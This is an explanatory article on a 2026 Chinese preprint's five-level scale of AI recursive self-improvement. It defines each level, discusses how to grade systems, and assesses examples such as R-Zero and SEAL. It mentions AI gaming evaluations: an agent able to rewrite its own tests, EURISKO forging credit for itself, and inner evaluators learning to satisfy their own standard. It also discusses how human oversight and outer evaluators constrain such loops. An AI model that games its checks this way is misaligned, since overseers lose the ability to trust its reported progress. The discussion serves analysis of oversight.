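# The five-level scale of AI recursive self-improvement proposed by Chinese researchers in September 2026

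## The preprint and the idea it grades

In recursive self-improvement (RSI), the improvements an AI system keeps make it better at producing further improvements. Thirty-five researchers in China proposed a five-level scale for RSI in a September 2026 preprint, *The Last AI Built by Humans: Toward Genuine Recursive Self-Improvement*. The scale sorts AI systems by how much of their own improvement they direct. A Level 1 system carries out upgrades that people designed, while a Level 5 system can redesign the improvement process itself.

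The authors posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv on 10 September and revised it on 15 September, according to The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026). Their affiliations include Tsinghua University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Shanghai AI Lab, the technology company ByteDance and a new company, Theseus Labs. They defined the levels and applied them to 491 existing research papers. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and no standards body has adopted the scale.

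News of it travelled fast. On 14 September IBTimes UK's *'The Last AI Built by Humans'* (2026) presented the paper to English readers as part of a race among Chinese firms. A day later the Chinese technology outlet ifanr was already treating RSI as a term that had flooded social media, in 爱范儿's *号称人类造的最后一个AI要来了，刷屏全网的RSI是什么* (2026), a wry piece that placed it next in line after "AGI" among the industry's buzzwords. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, followed on 16 September, and the Singapore broadcaster CNA on 18 September with CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026). General science readers met the scale later, on 30 October, through Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*

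Some headlines claimed more than the paper did. IBTimes UK wrote of AI "that no longer needs human engineers", and CNA's full headline ended with "without human intervention". As The Rundown AI pointed out, even at Level 5 the authors still allow for people to set objectives, protect the evaluations, grant access to resources and veto releases.

### The parts of an improvement loop

One example is a coding agent that fixes bugs in other people's software and edits its own tools. The agent is built around a language model, whose *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model produces. On its own, the model only generates text. The *harness* is the software around it (prompts, tools, memory, control code) that turns it into a working agent. The harness gives the model a bug report, runs the commands the model writes and returns the results.

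Now suppose the agent has a poor search tool, one that lists the files containing a word but omits the lines where the word occurs. The agent wastes much of its time opening files. One round of self-improvement might go as follows:

1. The agent reads the logs of its failed attempts and proposes a search tool that shows the matching lines.
2. It writes the new tool and installs it in a copy of its harness.
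3. The copy works through a batch of bug reports, and an automatic test suite counts the successful fixes.
4. If the count has gone up, the new tool replaces the old one. Otherwise the copy goes in the bin, and the agent tries something else.

This repeated cycle is the *improvement loop*. The *improver* is whatever proposes and makes the changes, here the model and the instructions for finding faults in its own tools. The *evaluator* is the test, judge or measure that determines whether a change stays, here the test suite and the rule that the count must rise. The new search tool is a *retained change* because it still affects the agent's later tasks. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) uses "harness" and "improver" in much the same way, and counts changes to weights, prompts, memory, tools, skills or harness code as persistent if they affect later tasks.

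Other loops change more than a search tool. They write their results into training data, model weights, the computing infrastructure that trains the next model, or a company's whole development process. The pseudonymous Chinese technology writer 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026), in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*, sorts current research by where the results go and finds the same cycle of proposing a change, running it, checking it, storing what works and starting again. In most of this work, people still choose the goal, the evaluation and the budget.

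The evaluator is the part most likely to spoil the result, because the loop keeps any change that passes, whether or not it is a real improvement. Chen and colleagues cite a robotics study in which successive changes to a robot's skills passed their tests, yet the robot never succeeded at the target task. An older example is EURISKO, a program from 1981 that learned to forge contributions in its own list of discoverers. The episode appears in 虎嗅网's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese primer on RSI.

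### Better answers, better systems, better improvers

Three things go by the name of self-improvement, and the coding agent can do all of them.

A coding agent can improve its answer within a single task. If its first patch fails, for example, it can read the error message and write a second patch that works. The agent has spent more computation on that task, but it retains nothing for the next bug report and will make the same mistake again.

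The agent can also make lasting improvements to itself. With the new search tool, it might fix 50 out of 100 unfamiliar bugs instead of 40 (the numbers are invented). That gain may be worth a lot of money to whoever runs the agent, but it does not by itself mean that the agent has become any better at finding the next improvement.

Finally, it can improve its ability to improve. For example, the agent might rewrite the instructions it follows when looking for faults in its own tools, so that twenty proposals produce three useful changes instead of one, given the same starting agent and budget. This step makes self-improvement recursive because gains from one round raise the yield of later rounds.

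In a coding agent, the last two are hard to separate because the agent uses the same tools to repair other people's software and to edit its own. A better search tool could well speed up both. 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 distinguishes them as most researchers would: an agent that fixes more bugs has become more capable, but its improvement is recursive only if its changes to tools, prompts and workflow also make the next round of self-editing more efficient. Whether they do has to be measured, because, as Chen and colleagues note, an improver that a system can edit is not necessarily more effective. A loop whose improver never changes can still deliver gains round after round, and many useful systems work that way. In the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wen (2026) likewise says that repeated optimisation by itself does not establish recursive improvement.

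Chen and colleagues also include changes to the evaluator or to the definition of success. These need separate treatment because they can change the score while the system stays the same. If the coding agent could rewrite its own test suite, an increase in fixed bugs might mean better repairs or only easier tests.

There is less agreement on how much the "self" in self-improvement should cover. The coding agent is a single program, but *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines RSI more broadly, as AI helping with its own research and development, which yields better AI systems that help still more. There "self" is a purely structural term with no philosophical meaning. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also describes loops made up of AI agents, human researchers, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure, in which no program rewrites itself. On this reading, an entire laboratory could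 improve itself recursively. The broad definition is sensible but easy to abuse, because nearly every AI company now uses AI in its research. The same work therefore adds a condition that a growing share of AI labour is not evidence of RSI unless the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement.

### From Good's argument to tested code

The idea goes back to at least 1965, when the British mathematician and cryptographer I. J. Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, since that is an intellectual activity too. The machines it designed would design still better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good concluded that such a machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) quotes this line, and the title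 of the Chinese preprint closely resembles it. In the 2000s the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made the idea more precise under the name "seed AI". According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), he meant self-improvement that increases a system's capacity to improve, as opposed to its performance on some task.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the strictest version in 2003 with the Gödel machine, a design for a program that may rewrite any part of its own code if it first proves mathematically, from its stated assumptions, that the rewrite is beneficial. Such a proof is almost never possible in practical systems, so researchers now run the changed system and test whether it does better. Testing made self-improving agents possible to build, but it also makes them depend heavily on the evaluator, because they accept a change when its score rises.

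### Why the authors wanted a scale

One motive for RSI is the rising financial and computational cost of developing more advanced models, which the preprint examines, according to Live Science. The hope is that future models will direct their own training and development, use the lessons of each round in the next, and eventually produce new generations with minimal human input. RSI won't necessarily reduce these costs, because every proposal a loop tries uses computing time, including the many it discards. IBTimes UK listed compute constraints among the obstacles the paper raises.

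The word "genuine" in the paper's title shows the other motive. By the summer of 2026 people were using "self-improvement" to mean different things. The phrase became popular on social media after Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported in June that Claude was writing 80 percent of the company's code, up from less than 5 percent before the preview release of its coding tool, Claude Code. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic added that the trend pointed toward AI systems that "design and refine themselves". But the figure measures only how much of one company's code Claude writes, not whether each version of Claude is better than the last at improving its successor.

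OpenAI used "self-improvement" in yet another sense when it released GPT-5.6 in July 2026. It published a "self-improvement" score of 57.9 percent for the version called Sol, against 41.7 percent for GPT-5.5. According to 虎嗅网, the score reflects how well a model does the work of an AI laboratory, such as debugging research systems, speeding up the low-level programs that run on graphics chips, running machine-learning experiments and helping to improve another model. OpenAI did not publish the full set of tasks, their weights or the formula that combines them. A model that scores well has skills that RSI would need, but the percentage does not measure how far RSI has progressed.

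Academic papers use the term just as loosely. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a paper on skills for robots, lists several systems with RSI in their names or descriptions. RSIAgent explores an environment and builds a memory of it without changing the model's weights, while EmbodiedRSI revises code and skills in the harness around a robot's model. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues read 114 studies in full. In 90 of them, the researchers described their own loop or system as RSI, but only 26 studies claimed a better improvement procedure, which is what would make the improvement recursive. This count supports the complaint that the term is used loosely, though it came a month after the preprint and so cannot have prompted the scale.

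A shared scale lets readers distinguish a system that carries out a fixed recipe from one that chooses what to learn next, even when their developers advertise both as "self-improving AI". The preprint grades systems by control, meaning which decisions about improvement have passed from people to the system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly argues, in discussing risk, that anyone who calls a process autonomous RSI should specify how much human involvement remains and where. Control is separate from effectiveness, however. A system might direct every step of its own improvement and make no progress, while a process closely directed by people might make large gains.

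Several of the authors' organisations build systems that the paper discusses, so some of its placements are developers' assessments of their own work, and they have an interest in the result. This is common in machine learning, where the people who know a system best are usually the people who made it, and it does not make the definitions less usable. However, outsiders should check those placements against what the systems have demonstrably done.

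## The five levels and how to assign one to a system

At each level of the scale, people hand one more decision about improvement to the system. At Level 1, the system carries out people's designs. At Level 2 it chooses the improvement, at Level 3 it also decides what experience to learn from, at Level 4 it also keeps adapting after deployment, and at Level 5 it redesigns the improvement process. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026), a mathematical study of how AI agents check their work, lists the five levels as control over execution, strategy, experience, adaptation in deployment and inherited improvement mechanisms.

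The bug-fixing agent can move through every level of the scale if one thing about it changes at each step. It has to start below Level 2, because it showed Level 2 behaviour when it replaced its search tool, by reading its own logs and finding the fault itself.

### One agent at five levels

At Level 1, the engineers who run the agent spot the weak search tool themselves. They tell the agent to write a better one, try it on 200 practice bugs and install it if the agent fixes at least five more than before. The agent writes the code, runs the trial and installs the tool, which then stays in its harness. The engineers supply everything else: the idea, the practice bugs, the test environment and the rule for keeping a change.

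A Level 1 system can still do a great deal of work. Suppose the engineers write a procedure for retraining the agent's model every night on that day's successful fixes. The agent might follow it unsupervised for a year and stay at Level 1, because people designed what happens in each round. Live Science describes development at the lower levels as largely human-led, which is true of the decisions even where machines do nearly all the labour.

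To move the agent to Level 2, the engineers drop their instruction and give it only the goal of fixing more of the 200 practice bugs. The agent has to work out why it fails and what to do about it. It might build the search tool, rewrite its prompt, add a memory of past bugs or retrain its model. The engineers still supply the bugs, the environment and the rule for keeping a change, and the agent keeps whichever change passes. The Rundown AI describes this level as AI that diagnoses its weak spots and decides how to fix them.

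The diagnosis matters because a program can pick a change without understanding its failures. If engineers list fifty settings and a program tries them all and keeps the best, people have still set the strategy. Automated machine learning, an established practice, mostly works this way. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as largely a search over the settings of a training procedure. Such a search fits better at Level 1, although the border is not sharp, because a program given a long enough list has nearly as much freedom as one given no list.

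A Level 2 agent can find only the weaknesses that its practice bugs expose. If just 4 of the 200 involve timing faults, where a program fails because two of its parts run in an unlucky order, the agent can fail to fix all 4 and lose almost nothing on its score. A Level 3 agent decides what to practise. It makes new timing faults by breaking working programs, builds an environment that reproduces the unlucky order every time, and trains on the results. People still supply the computing budget, the programs it may break and a final test. The agent retains what it has learned, and perhaps the new practice bugs as well. One risk is that it may write exercises that are too easy.

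How much a system must decide for itself at Level 3 is open to dispute. Outsiders made an early attempt to apply the scale in *Compile Once, Run Cheap*, in which a language model writes a skill for a two-armed robot in simulation, studies how the skill fails and rewrites it. The paper says this loop covers the first three levels, and it counts the practice as acquiring experience. But people wrote the task descriptions and fixed the set of practice scenes on which the model received feedback. A strict reader would put the loop at Level 2, because the model chose only the extra practice runs it made while writing.

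So far, all the learning has happened at the developer's site, where engineers freeze each finished version before shipping it to customers to fix bugs. At Level 4 the agent keeps improving at the customer's site. Suppose a customer's reviewers reject a third of its patches because the patches break an unwritten house rule about recording errors. The agent compares the rejected patches with the accepted ones, works out the rule and adds a check to its harness that it applies from then on. People supply the work, the permissions, the reviewers' verdicts and the procedure by which the agent improves. The check stays, though perhaps only at this customer's site, since another firm may have the opposite rule.

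The Rundown AI describes Levels 3 and 4 as handing over decisions about what a model learns next and how it adapts in use. Adapting after deployment is therefore not enough to put a system at Level 4. For decades, spam filters have retrained whenever users mark a message, but they follow a procedure that people wrote. Decisions about what to learn and how to adapt are harder to make well after deployment than during development, because there are no known correct answers to check against, feedback may arrive weeks late, and a bad change damages real work.

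At the first four levels, the agent improves by following a procedure its engineers set. It reads a failed attempt, proposes one change, tests the change on the full batch of bugs and keeps it if the score rises. At Level 5, the agent can rewrite this procedure. It reviews sixty of its past proposals and finds that those based on a single failure rarely passed, while those based on several similar failures often did. So it changes the procedure to collect ten similar failures before each proposal and to test the proposal on a small batch first. The next round uses the new procedure, and later versions of the agent start with it.

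The preprint reserves the word "genuine" for this level. At lower levels, people build the procedure that finds and selects improvements, and the system's gains depend on how good that procedure is. Zhou and colleagues add that people design such a procedure for particular tasks and usually have to re-engineer it for new ones. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) makes the same distinction, defining recursion by whether a retained modification changes how the system produces its next improvement.

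### Questions for assigning a level

Anyone grading a system first has to choose a baseline and decide what counts as part of the system. Zhou and colleagues use the system's state at the start of the period over which its developers claim improvement. They count an outside process, such as a training server, as part of the system if the improvement procedure calls on it and it writes its results into the system. Under their definition of self-improvement, no person may write into the weights, the harness or the improvement procedure during that period. If an engineer rewrites the bug-fixing agent's prompt by hand, the resulting gain came from the engineer and should not raise the agent's level.

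Five questions then lead to a level:

1. Has the system carried out a change to itself that lasts beyond the task in which it made the change? If so, it is at Level 1 or above. If not, it has no place on the scale.
2. Who chose the update? If the system diagnosed the problem and picked the remedy, it meets Level 2.
3. Who wrote the practice tasks, and who designed the environment for trying them? If the system decides what experience it needs and arranges to get it, it meets Level 3.
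4. After people put the system to use, does it decide how to adapt to what it meets there, and do those changes last? If so, it meets Level 4.
5. Can the system alter the procedure that produces later updates, and have later rounds run under the altered procedure? If so, it meets Level 5.

For the invented agent, the answers change one at a time.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
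|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the change? | Agent | Agent | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| Who chooses it? | Engineers | Agent | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| Who sets the practice bugs and their environment? | Engineers | Engineers | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| Who decides how to adapt at the customer's site? | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Agent | Agent |
| Who revises the improvement procedure? | Engineers | Engineers | Engineers | Engineers | Agent |
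| What is newly retained? | The search tool the engineers ordered | Whichever change passed | Lessons from self-made bugs | A check for the house rule | A new way of finding changes |

The answers should be based on the logs of what the system did during the period. A developer's statement that an agent "can rewrite any part of its own code" is not enough to answer even the second question, because an agent with that permission may have only followed its engineers' orders.

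The fifth question, whether the agent has altered the procedure that produces later updates, is the hardest to answer from the outside. An agent that installs a better search tool and also uses it on its own code has in one sense done so, since the next round will go faster. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* distinguishes accepted changes that alter what the improver has to work with from those that alter the mechanism later rounds inherit. The search tool is the first kind of change. Only the second kind, such as rewriting the rules for choosing, testing and accepting changes, should count toward Level 5, because otherwise nearly every coding agent that edits its own tools would reach the top of the scale.

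The same study recommends keeping separate version records for the deployed system, the improver and the rule that selects changes. These records let an outsider see which of the three a change altered. The name or location of the edited file doesn't reliably show this, because the effect of an edit depends on how the system uses the file.

### What people keep at Level 5

In the preprint, people still control objectives, evaluations, resources and releases even at Level 5. The bug-fixing agent's objective, for example, might be to fix bugs without breaking features that customers use. The agent may redesign how it searches for improvements, but it may not decide that closing a bug report unread counts as a fix. If its new procedure needs ten times as much computing power, people have to approve the increase first. They can also compare each new version with the old one and refuse to release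 it.

The veto applies only to releases, but The Rundown AI points out that an agent kept inside a laboratory could shape later models before any public release. Engineers who want to control internal versions need a separate rule for them.

Protecting the evaluation is more complicated, because a Level 5 agent may try to change its own tests, and sometimes it should, for instance if its practice batch contains too few timing faults. Zhou and colleagues' framework for robots handles this with two evaluators. The improvement procedure uses the inner one in every round to decide what to keep, and may revise it. The outer one sits outside the system and judges every revision of the inner one, using tasks and a scoring rule that the improvement procedure cannot read, train on or modify. Without this outer check, an inner evaluator that judged its own revisions could learn to satisfy its own standard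 without getting any better. The outer evaluator also needs upkeep. When people add new tasks to it, old and new scores are no longer comparable, so they have to retest the earlier versions or compare all versions on a subset of tasks that never changes.

A protected test can still miss mistakes. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* gives the example of a small program that looks up an item in a three-item list and should return a default value for any position outside the list. An incomplete repair passes a check of four positions but returns the last item for position −1. A check of all eight positions in the specification catches the mistake. A system's level on the scale does not indicate which kind of check it faces. In the paper's formal terms, a level of autonomy does not determine the depth of verification, which is the number of alternating rounds of proposal and challenge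 an answer must survive.

Huxiu's primer *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026) recommends similar safeguards for self-improving systems in general: a final veto, hidden evaluations and separate permissions. In the preprint, people may keep these powers at Level 5, but the definition of the level does not depend on them. The bug-fixing agent would still be at Level 5 if the engineers gave up all four. A buyer or regulator who hears that a system has reached Level 5 therefore has to ask separately who can stop a release.

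### Hard cases

Many systems will have one part at a high level and another at a low level. The bug-fixing agent might choose its own practice tasks and decide how to rewrite its harness, while its engineers retrain the underlying model once a month by a fixed recipe. Its harness would then be at Level 3 and its weights at Level 1, so an average would give the wrong level for both.

The developers of ZGCM-1, an open language model for mathematics and search, ran into this problem when they rated how far AI had taken over their own research work. They used a different scale, which grades autonomy in research and development from L1 to L5. Running experiments and deployment engineering came out at L4, the design of model architectures and learning algorithms at L2, and the other seven kinds of task at L3. One of the 99 individual ratings was L5. *ZGCM-1* (2026) concludes that it is better to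 grade autonomy task by task than to give the whole workflow one grade. The same approach suits the preprint's scale. A rating such as "Level 3 for the harness, Level 1 for the weights" is only a few words longer than a single number and prevents most misunderstandings.

Changes that do not last, such as a second patch within a single task, should get no level, because the preprint's scale starts at Level 1. Zhou and colleagues use a separate grade, L0, for systems that make no retained change of their own, and *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) also reserves L0 for adaptation within a single task.

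It is not always obvious whether a change has lasted, because a memory file may survive for months without the agent ever opening it. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) therefore calls for evidence that later versions inherit a change and use it. Where the system stores the change matters less. Lu (2026) notes in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* that an agent can retain a capability in an external memory or a library of skills while its model's weights stay the same. The grader only has to say whether the level belongs to the model or to the whole agent.

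Retention puts a system on the scale, but it may be less useful than it appears. Lu tested this with a program that learns yes-or-no rules by questioning a teacher who always answers correctly. An editable list determined which questions the program asked first, and halfway through the experiment the most common kind of input changed. After the change, a learner that kept revising its list from task to task could guarantee its answers for about 50 percent of inputs, averaged over the questioning period, compared with 9 percent for a learner with a frozen list. But a learner that discarded its list and started a new search for every task reached 45 percent, and a simple method that picked its questions from the current sample beat all three with less computation.

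*Compile Once, Run Cheap* reports a similar pattern in robotics. In all eight of its controlled comparisons, a session that inherited the previous version of a skill produced a better version than a session that started from scratch. Against the best of several fresh attempts, the inherited versions won only five comparisons and lost three.

The most contentious case is a system that can edit its improver but never makes it better. Suppose the bug-fixing agent changes its improvement procedure and passes the change on, but the new procedure yields three useful changes from every twenty proposals, just as the old one did. According to Lu, the preprint calls a system "structural L5" if it inherits and reuses changes to its improvement mechanism, and "effective L5" only if those changes lead to better successors at comparable budgets and under independent assessment. The bug-fixing agent would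 be structural L5.

This distinction is useful, but it makes "Level 5" ambiguous without a qualifier. A developer could truthfully claim the level for a system whose improver has got worse. Logs can establish structural Level 5, because they record whether the system revised its procedure and whether later rounds used the revision. Effective Level 5 requires *improver gain*: if an early and a late version of the improver each work on the same system with equal resources, the late version must build the better successors. The log of a single run can't establish that. Anyone who reports a Level 5 system should say which version they mean.

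Permission to edit its improvement procedure does not by itself raise an agent's level. If the agent never uses that permission, no later round has run under an altered procedure, and the agent stays at the level its other answers support. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) separates a claim from its level of support, and the same distinction is useful here. The developers can describe the permission as a design feature without changing the level.

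### Do the levels form a ladder?

A system can meet one level without meeting the level below it. For example, the agent at the customer's site could learn the house rule from its daily work, even if its engineers had written every practice bug it ever saw. That agent would meet Level 4 but fail Level 3, because it doesn't choose the experience it learns from.

A system can also have the Level 5 ability without having all the lower ones. Hyperagents is a research system in which both the agent that performs tasks and the agent that improves it can be modified. According to *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, its main experiments kept the distribution of tasks and the outer process that selects and evaluates candidates fixed. The system could therefore revise its improver while people still chose its tasks. Even the bottom two levels can occur separately, since a model might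 diagnose a fault and prescribe the remedy while engineers build it by hand.

Several groups have concluded from cases like these that a single scale is not enough. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes self-improving systems along three structural dimensions and stresses that these "need not increase together". One dimension is how much of the loop, from generating tasks to committing changes, a system closes for itself. This covers much of what the preprint spreads over Levels 1 to 3. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) places each method in a space of nine design dimensions. Zhou and colleagues cross two criteria and cite another survey's warning against collapsing independent dimensions into a single autonomy ladder.

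The objection is logically correct, but there are reasons for the order of the levels. Level 5 belongs at the top because the improvement procedure governs the other decisions. An agent that can rewrite that procedure could, for example, add a step in which it writes its own practice bugs. Level 3 also sensibly follows Level 2, as the system moves from choosing how to fix a problem to choosing the experience that reveals problems. Level 4 fits the order least well because it mainly concerns when and where the system makes a decision, while the other levels concern which decision it makes. Levels 3 and 4 are better seen as side by side, since a system can reach either without the other.

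A system can meet the criteria for a high level while failing a question for a lower one. It is better to assign such a system the highest level it meets, provided the gaps are always reported with the level. "Structural Level 5, with tasks chosen by people and no learning after deployment" is clumsy, but "Level 5" alone would misrepresent the system. A strict grader could instead stop at the first question the system fails. An agent that practises on its engineers' bugs would then be at Level 2, and the grade would hide the most important fact about it, that it rewrites its own improver.

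## Systems graded at Levels 1 to 4

The preprint classifies 491 papers, most of them at the low end of the scale. According to The Rundown AI, 75.4 percent are at Levels 1 and 2 and 5.9 percent are at Level 5, which leaves 18.7 percent at Levels 3 and 4. These shares work out to 370, 29 and 92 papers, respectively.

These are shares of papers, so a paper on an obscure prototype counts as much as one on a product with a million users. The shares also depend on how the researchers searched for papers and settled doubtful grades, which The Rundown AI's summary doesn't cover. The sample and the question make a large difference. In Chen and colleagues' audit, 23 percent of studies claimed a better improvement procedure, about four times the preprint's share at Level 5. Both counts could be accurate, because Chen and colleagues recorded claims and most of their studies already used the RSI label.

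The combined figure for Levels 1 and 2 also doesn't show how many systems choose their own improvements. A summary box on the website Huxiu, above its repost of 爱范儿's article, puts most current systems at Levels 2 and 3, but the article itself contains no count. That would be true of the 491 papers only if at least 154 of the 370 in the combined group were at Level 2. The shares don't show how well any of the systems work, either. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* points out in its comparison of surveys that autonomy and strength of evidence are separate.

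### Levels 1 and 2

The researchers' examples at the two lowest levels are OpenAI's Symphony, Anthropic's Agent Skills, Microsoft's Agent Lightning and the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The list comes from a promotional article by the Chinese technology outlet Jiqizhixin, reposted on PEdaily. The four have little in common technically, and at least two are tools that deserve different grades depending on how people use them.

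Symphony is an open-source program that manages coding agents. It watches a project board, opens a separate workspace for each task and runs an agent there until the work is ready for review. People write the tasks, so the agents carry out human designs, as at Level 1. But most of the tasks change a customer's software rather than the agents. Symphony belongs on the scale only when the tasks concern the agents' own tools or instructions, or when "the system" includes the software the agents are building.

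Agent Skills are folders of instructions and scripts for an AI agent. The agent first sees only each skill's name and a short description, and it loads the full text if the description matches the task. 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 traces the idea to Voyager, a 2023 program that played Minecraft, saved each new action as code and combined saved actions in harder tasks. An agent's level depends on how the skill was created, even if the resulting file is identical. If an engineer writes the skill, the agent has not changed itself and has no level. An agent that writes a skill when told to is at Level 1, and one that notices a recurring failure and decides that a new skill would fix it is at Level 2.

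An agent that keeps a written manual of its experience gradually loses useful details if it rewrites the whole manual after every round, and repeated requests to improve a prompt tend to make it shorter and vaguer. ACE, a method that 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 describes, divides the work among three roles. One does the tasks, another analyses successes and failures, and the third merges the lessons into the manual by adding entries or making local edits. The reported gains were 10.6 percent on agent tasks and 8.6 percent on financial ones, with no change to the model's weights.

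Agent Lightning changes the weights of the language model in an existing agent through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. It records every call the agent makes to the model, and at the end of the task a scoring rule gives a reward, for example for a database query that returns the right rows. Agent Lightning then divides the credit among the calls (in its simplest form each gets the same reward), and a training algorithm adjusts the weights. Developers need to change very little of the agent's code, but they still choose the tasks, the reward and the algorithm, so a typical run is Level 1.

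DeepSeek-R1 is the hardest of the four to place. Its developers trained it largely on problems with checkable answers. As 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 explains, a program can compare a mathematical answer with the known one or run the code the model wrote, which reduces the need for human graders. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and training makes the better-than-average ones more likely. This raised the accuracy of an early version, R1-Zero, from 15.6 to 71.0 percent on a 2024 American mathematics competition. The model also began to recheck its work and spend longer on hard problems without being shown how.

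R1-Zero fits Level 1 better than Level 2, even though its gain was larger than many Level 2 systems achieve. In one sense the model chose for itself to recheck its work, because DeepSeek's researchers did not write that habit into the training. But rechecking is a strategy for solving problems, and Level 2 requires a strategy for self-improvement. R1-Zero never decided to train differently after examining its failures, and the researchers ran the same procedure from start to finish.

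SEAL, a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, illustrates Level 2 more clearly. A language model receives a new passage to learn and writes a study plan, which includes the training examples to generate, their format and sometimes the learning rate and number of passes over the data. The system then trains the model according to the plan and tests the result, and an outer loop rewards the model for plans that worked. 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 reports that accuracy on questions about new passages rose from 32.7 to 47.0 percent after two rounds of this outer training. In a separate test with few examples, a small model's success rate rose from 20 to 72.5 percent.

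Researchers supply SEAL's passages and outer loop, and the model can vary only how it studies. The method also takes a lot of computation, since judging one plan means training and testing a model. Repeated changes to the weights can erase older abilities. SEAL's developers recommend keeping plain facts in an external memory and writing only lasting habits into the weights.

An experiment at Anthropic goes further, but it is unclear what counts as the "self" being improved. In it, the weaker model Claude Sonnet 5 worked on the safety behaviour of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. According to 爱范儿, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 approaches in about 60 hours. Its final choice used only about 2,400 training examples and brought the early model close to the released Opus 4.8 on a set of alignment tests chosen by people. Sonnet 5 chose the remedy and could generate training data, so the work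 looks like Level 2 with some of Level 3. But Sonnet 5 itself did not improve. The experiment can be graded only if the system is taken to be Anthropic's whole process for developing models, and the grade must then also reflect the many decisions that Anthropic's staff make elsewhere in that process.

### How R-Zero sets its own problems

The researchers cite R-Zero, from the Chinese technology company Tencent and several American universities, as their example at Level 3. It trains a language model in mathematics without any problems or answers written by people. Earlier methods still needed some human-written material. In STaR (2022), for instance, a model trained on its own reasoning whenever it reached the right answer, but people supplied the questions and answers.

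One round of R-Zero goes as follows:

1. The researchers make two copies of the same base model, a *challenger* that writes problems and a *solver* that answers them.
2. The challenger writes a problem, and the solver answers it ten times. The most common answer becomes the problem's *pseudo-label*, a stand-in for a correct answer that nobody has checked.
3. The challenger earns the highest reward when half of the solver's answers match the pseudo-label, and loses some reward for repeating itself. Training on these rewards makes it better at finding problems of the right difficulty.
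4. The trained challenger then writes about 8,000 problems. The system keeps those on which between three and seven of the solver's ten answers agree with the pseudo-label.
5. The solver trains on the problems it kept, with a reward for each answer that matches the pseudo-label. The next round starts with the improved solver and a challenger that has to find harder problems.

If *p* is the share of answers that match the pseudo-label, the challenger's reward before any penalty is 1 − 2|*p* − ½|. The reward is 1 when five out of ten answers match, 0.8 when six match and 0 when all ten do. Problems with about half the answers matching are the most useful for training because the solver learns from the contrast between rewarded and unrewarded answers, and it learns nothing when every answer gets the same reward. 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 compares the challenger to a teacher who looks for questions just within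 a pupil's reach.

The method worked at first. 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 reports that with Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, the average score on mathematics tests rose by 6.49 points and the score on general reasoning by 7.54. The reasoning score rose even though the challenger wrote only mathematics problems.

But *p* measures how often the solver's answers agree, not whether they are correct. Suppose the right answer to a problem is 14, and the solver answers 12 six times, 14 three times and 9 once. R-Zero records 12 as the answer and gives the challenger a high reward of 0.8 for the problem. In the next phase, it rewards the solver only for repeating the wrong answer.

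Such cases become more common as training goes on. The R-Zero team checked samples of pseudo-labels against answers from GPT-4o, a stronger model, and found that the labels' accuracy fell from 79 percent in the first round to 63 percent in the third. The challenger was finding harder problems, on which the solver's most common answer was less often right. The reward makes this worse because it favours problems on which the solver's answers are split, where a majority vote is least reliable. 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 notes that the solver's test performance also fell after several rounds.

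Absolute Zero, another method in which one model both sets and solves problems, avoids much of the trouble by using programming tasks. A code executor (software that runs the program and records what it does) checks whether each task is valid and whether the answer is correct, so the solver's mistakes are not treated as correct answers. This limits the method to problems that can be checked by running code. People don't write the problems in either method, so the two don't differ on the scale's criterion of who chooses the experience, even though Absolute Zero is much better protected against its own errors.

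Giving R-Zero a single level can also mislead. It decides what the solver practises, which is the mark of Level 3. But people fixed the alternation between challenger and solver, the reward formula and the training algorithm, so R-Zero never diagnoses a weakness and picks a remedy. It therefore fails the test for Level 2, and a strict grader who stopped at the first failure would put it at Level 1. 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 similarly says that R-Zero changes what the model learns but not how it learns. "Level 3, with a fixed training method" is a fair description.

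### Level 4 in commercial products

Factory, which sells coding agents, runs a system named Signals that uses a language model to search customers' sessions for signs of friction, such as a user rephrasing the same request three times or an agent repeatedly calling a tool that fails. Signals groups similar incidents and opens a repair task when a pattern becomes frequent enough. Factory's own coding agent can take on the task, and an accepted repair changes the product for later users.

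An ordinary crash reporter counts errors that engineers have defined in advance, but Signals interprets what happened and can find a kind of frustration that nobody had listed. This ability supports the Level 4 grade, provided the agent also decides what the repair should be. If an engineer approved each repair, that would not lower the grade, since people can veto releases at every level.

Signals has a weaker evaluator than Absolute Zero, whose executor can at least run the answer. Visible friction might fall because the product has improved, because annoyed customers have left, or because others have learned to avoid the feature that annoyed them. To distinguish these causes, Factory would have to give some customers the repaired version and others the old one over the same weeks.

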